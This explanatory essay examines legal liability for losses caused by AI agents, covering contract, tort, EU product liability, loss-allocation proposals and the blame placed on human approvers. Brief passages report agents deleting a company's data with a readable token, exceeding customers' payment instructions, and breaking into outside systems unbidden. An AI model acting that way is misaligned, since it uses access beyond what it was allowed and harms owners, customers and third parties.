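PocketOS suffered the immediate loss, but at least four parties had some control. Cursor's maker designed the software that determines when the agent must ask for permission. Anthropic trained the model. The cloud provider's system accepted a deletion authorized by a single token, and PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Even a reporter can confuse these parties, as Mallett's article does when it describes Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, which another company makes.

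The agent's apology is weak evidence for an investigator, as is any explanation an agent gives of its own conduct. The cloud provider's log of the request and the token's permissions would be stronger evidence. The two incidents are also limited as precedents because no person approved the damaging action in either case.

### Contracts that agents make

In law, an "agent" is a person who agrees to act on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. Kolt takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of American law. An AI purchasing agent does not meet it because software cannot agree to anything in the legal sense. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems, such as an agent that knows more than its user or has unclear authority.

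Contract law usually binds the user to what an agent agrees to, even if nobody reviewed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract without human review. If the purchasing agent orders €48,000 of equipment by mistake, the company cannot escape the contract just because nobody approved the order. A 2024 model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, likewise attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it.

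The law on mistakes is harder to apply to AI agents. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades. It examined what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake. That approach suits a program that always does the same thing with the same input, but it would reveal little about an agent built on a language model, because its developers did not write a rule for the specific purchase in dispute.

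Banks can also try to place the loss on their customers. Hong's *'You don't want rogue agents'* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on 13 October 2026 that the bank was blocking outside agents from customers' accounts. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank warned that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any losses. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) relays an Axios report, which Reuters could not verify, that some agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions. A customer whose agent did so may struggle to prove what she had permitted, because the agent used her login.

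### Blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing, as some have, that the AI rather than the company caused the harm. The prohibition has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of other people's fault. In a California lawsuit, the provider could not blame the agent for the €48,000 payment but could blame the finance officer who approved it. Her employer would gain little from blaming her, since a company generally answers for its employees' mistakes.

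A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), where the airline suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal awarded a passenger about C$812 for the chatbot's wrong advice on a bereavement fare. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot had only given advice, but a company would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for an agent it had given payment credentials.

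Suppliers of AI can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court in 2024 allowed a job applicant's discrimination claims against Workday, a software supplier, to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court did not find that Workday had discriminated.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar position on responsibility in September 2026. He criticised language that treats agents as independent actors and said that "audit trails tell the real story". In *A view from DC*, the commentator Zweifel-Keegan infers from these remarks that companies will need unalterable logs of who authorised each task and with what limits, but the FTC has not made this a rule.

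Hacking law fits agents less well, because the main US statute applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem in the Senate after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no settled answer for agents that breach an outside organisation without instructions.

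### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's main new liability law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defect even if it was not at fault.

The directive would not cover the €48,000 loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, or the loss of non-professional data, such as photographs deleted by a family's agent. A self-employed plumber who lost €48,000 in the same way would be a natural person but still could not claim, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. PocketOS could not claim because it is a company and the data it lost was business data.

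The rules on evidence would help such a family. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply with the disclosure order, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

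A provider that never kept action records has none to disclose, so that presumption may not apply. But the court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A provider therefore can't rely on poor records as a defence, and poor records leave it with little evidence to rebut this second presumption.

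Article 13 covers other people's contributions to the harm, which could include a reviewer's approval. Suppose an employee of a photo storage firm approves an agent's mistaken deletion of a customer's pictures. If a defect in the agent also caused the loss, the employee's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the customer. But if the customer herself was at fault for approving the deletion, the court may reduce or refuse her compensation. Providers thus have an incentive to ask consumers for approval often, whether or not the prompts help anyone decide. Courts could weaken that incentive by treating an approval as fault only if the prompt revealed the danger.

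Under other provisions, a provider cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. If it still controls the agent's software, it also cannot escape liability by proving that an update introduced the defect after the sale. A company that substantially modifies an agent outside the provider's control and then supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer itself.

National parliaments have to turn the directive into law, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's parliament had still not received a government bill by 4 December. People there may have to wait before they can rely on the new rules against a private company.

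A second directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI where someone was at fault. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. That reply is weak on compensation because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue.

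### Four ways to allocate the loss

One proposal would hold deployers liable for their agents as employers are for their employees. Kolt cites work by Anat Lior and Mihailis Diamantis that develops this comparison. The deployer decided to use the agent, gave it credentials and benefits from its work. A rejected job applicant also knows which company rejected her, but not which model the company uses.

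An employer can train an employee or threaten dismissal, but Kolt doubts that incentives and monitoring work as well on agents that act at great speed and for reasons nobody can interpret. Deployer liability can also leave the provider with too little reason to fix a fault. If one bad update costs each of 500 companies €2,000, few of them will think a lawsuit worthwhile, and the provider may pay almost nothing towards a total loss of €1 million.

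Provider liability handles that case much better, because the provider can correct the fault once for all 500 customers. Stanciuc quotes the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, for which everybody expects the manufacturer to pay. In the United States, former FTC chair Lina Khan argues that existing law can hold AI companies liable for dangerous products, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026).

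But a charger does one job, whereas customers choose an agent's tools, limits and tasks. It is also unclear what counts as a defect, since an agent that misdirects one payment in 10,000 may still be more reliable than the clerks who did the work before. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson objected to penalising the developer of a general-purpose writing tool for its possible misuse by others, and warned that this could discourage innovation.

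Liability could instead depend on control, so that each party is liable for failing to use the safeguards available to it. This comes closest to the ordinary idea of responsibility. If the provider designed a poor approval screen and the company then removed another field from it, both would be liable. However, the victim would have to prove who controlled what, and the defendants would hold most of the evidence.

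Joint and several liability reduces that burden. Suppose an outsider loses €48,000, and a court finds the deployer 60% and the provider 40% responsible. The outsider can collect the full amount from the deployer, which must then recover €19,200 from the provider. If the provider is bankrupt, the deployer bears that part too. The Product Liability Directive uses this arrangement when several businesses are liable for the same damage.

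Mandatory insurance would pay victims even when a small provider has no money. In 2020, the European Parliament recommended it for operators of high-risk AI, modeled on car insurance. Insurers could also charge less to companies with a working gate and good records. But they have little data on losses caused by agents to base prices on, and one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a day, which car accidents rarely do. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from policies. If insurers will not sell the cover, companies required to buy it will be unable to operate legally.

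These proposals can work together. When an outsider is harmed, it seems best to let them claim from the deployer, which is easy to identify, and to let the deployer recover from others according to how much control each had. Insurance could cover what a bankrupt party cannot pay. The company and its provider can settle much of this in advance by contract, including who keeps which records. But a small company usually has to accept standard terms, which may cap the provider's liability well below €48,000.

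### When the approver takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. In the best-known case, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

US accident investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of drivers and its failure to counter their complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some responsibility because she had a duty to watch the road, but the criminal case held only the person closest to the accident responsible, even though Uber had designed her job.

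Holding reviewers accountable can make them more careful. In an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), students worked on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Students accountable for other things, such as their speed, did not show the same benefit. A finance officer whose manager measures how quickly she clears requests may therefore be no more careful in reviewing them.

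The students could check the aid against other instruments, but an officer whose approval request hides the changed bank details has no such check, and threatening to punish the officer will not reveal the change. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often cannot do what these policies expect of them. Green also argued that such policies can shield the agencies and suppliers that chose the algorithm from accountability. The study did not test agents, but this argument would also apply to a company that names an approver mainly to protect itself.

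Courts may not accept that protection. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a consultant, expects that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, though this is an opinion about future trials. Monroy advises companies to document their controls. A certificate could be part of that documentation, but it would not prove that anyone checked this payment.

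A fair rule would hold the officer responsible only for what the request showed her or her job required her to look up, and only if she had time to consider it and was free to refuse. The company would answer for the rest. Her mistake is largely the company's if she had to decide on 240 requests that day, but she bears a real share of the responsibility if she had only three and this one stated that nobody had confirmed the new account. The relevant evidence is the request as she saw it, the number of others waiting, and what happened when she refused in the past. If the company overruled her last three refusals, it could hardly argue that she was free to refuse this request.
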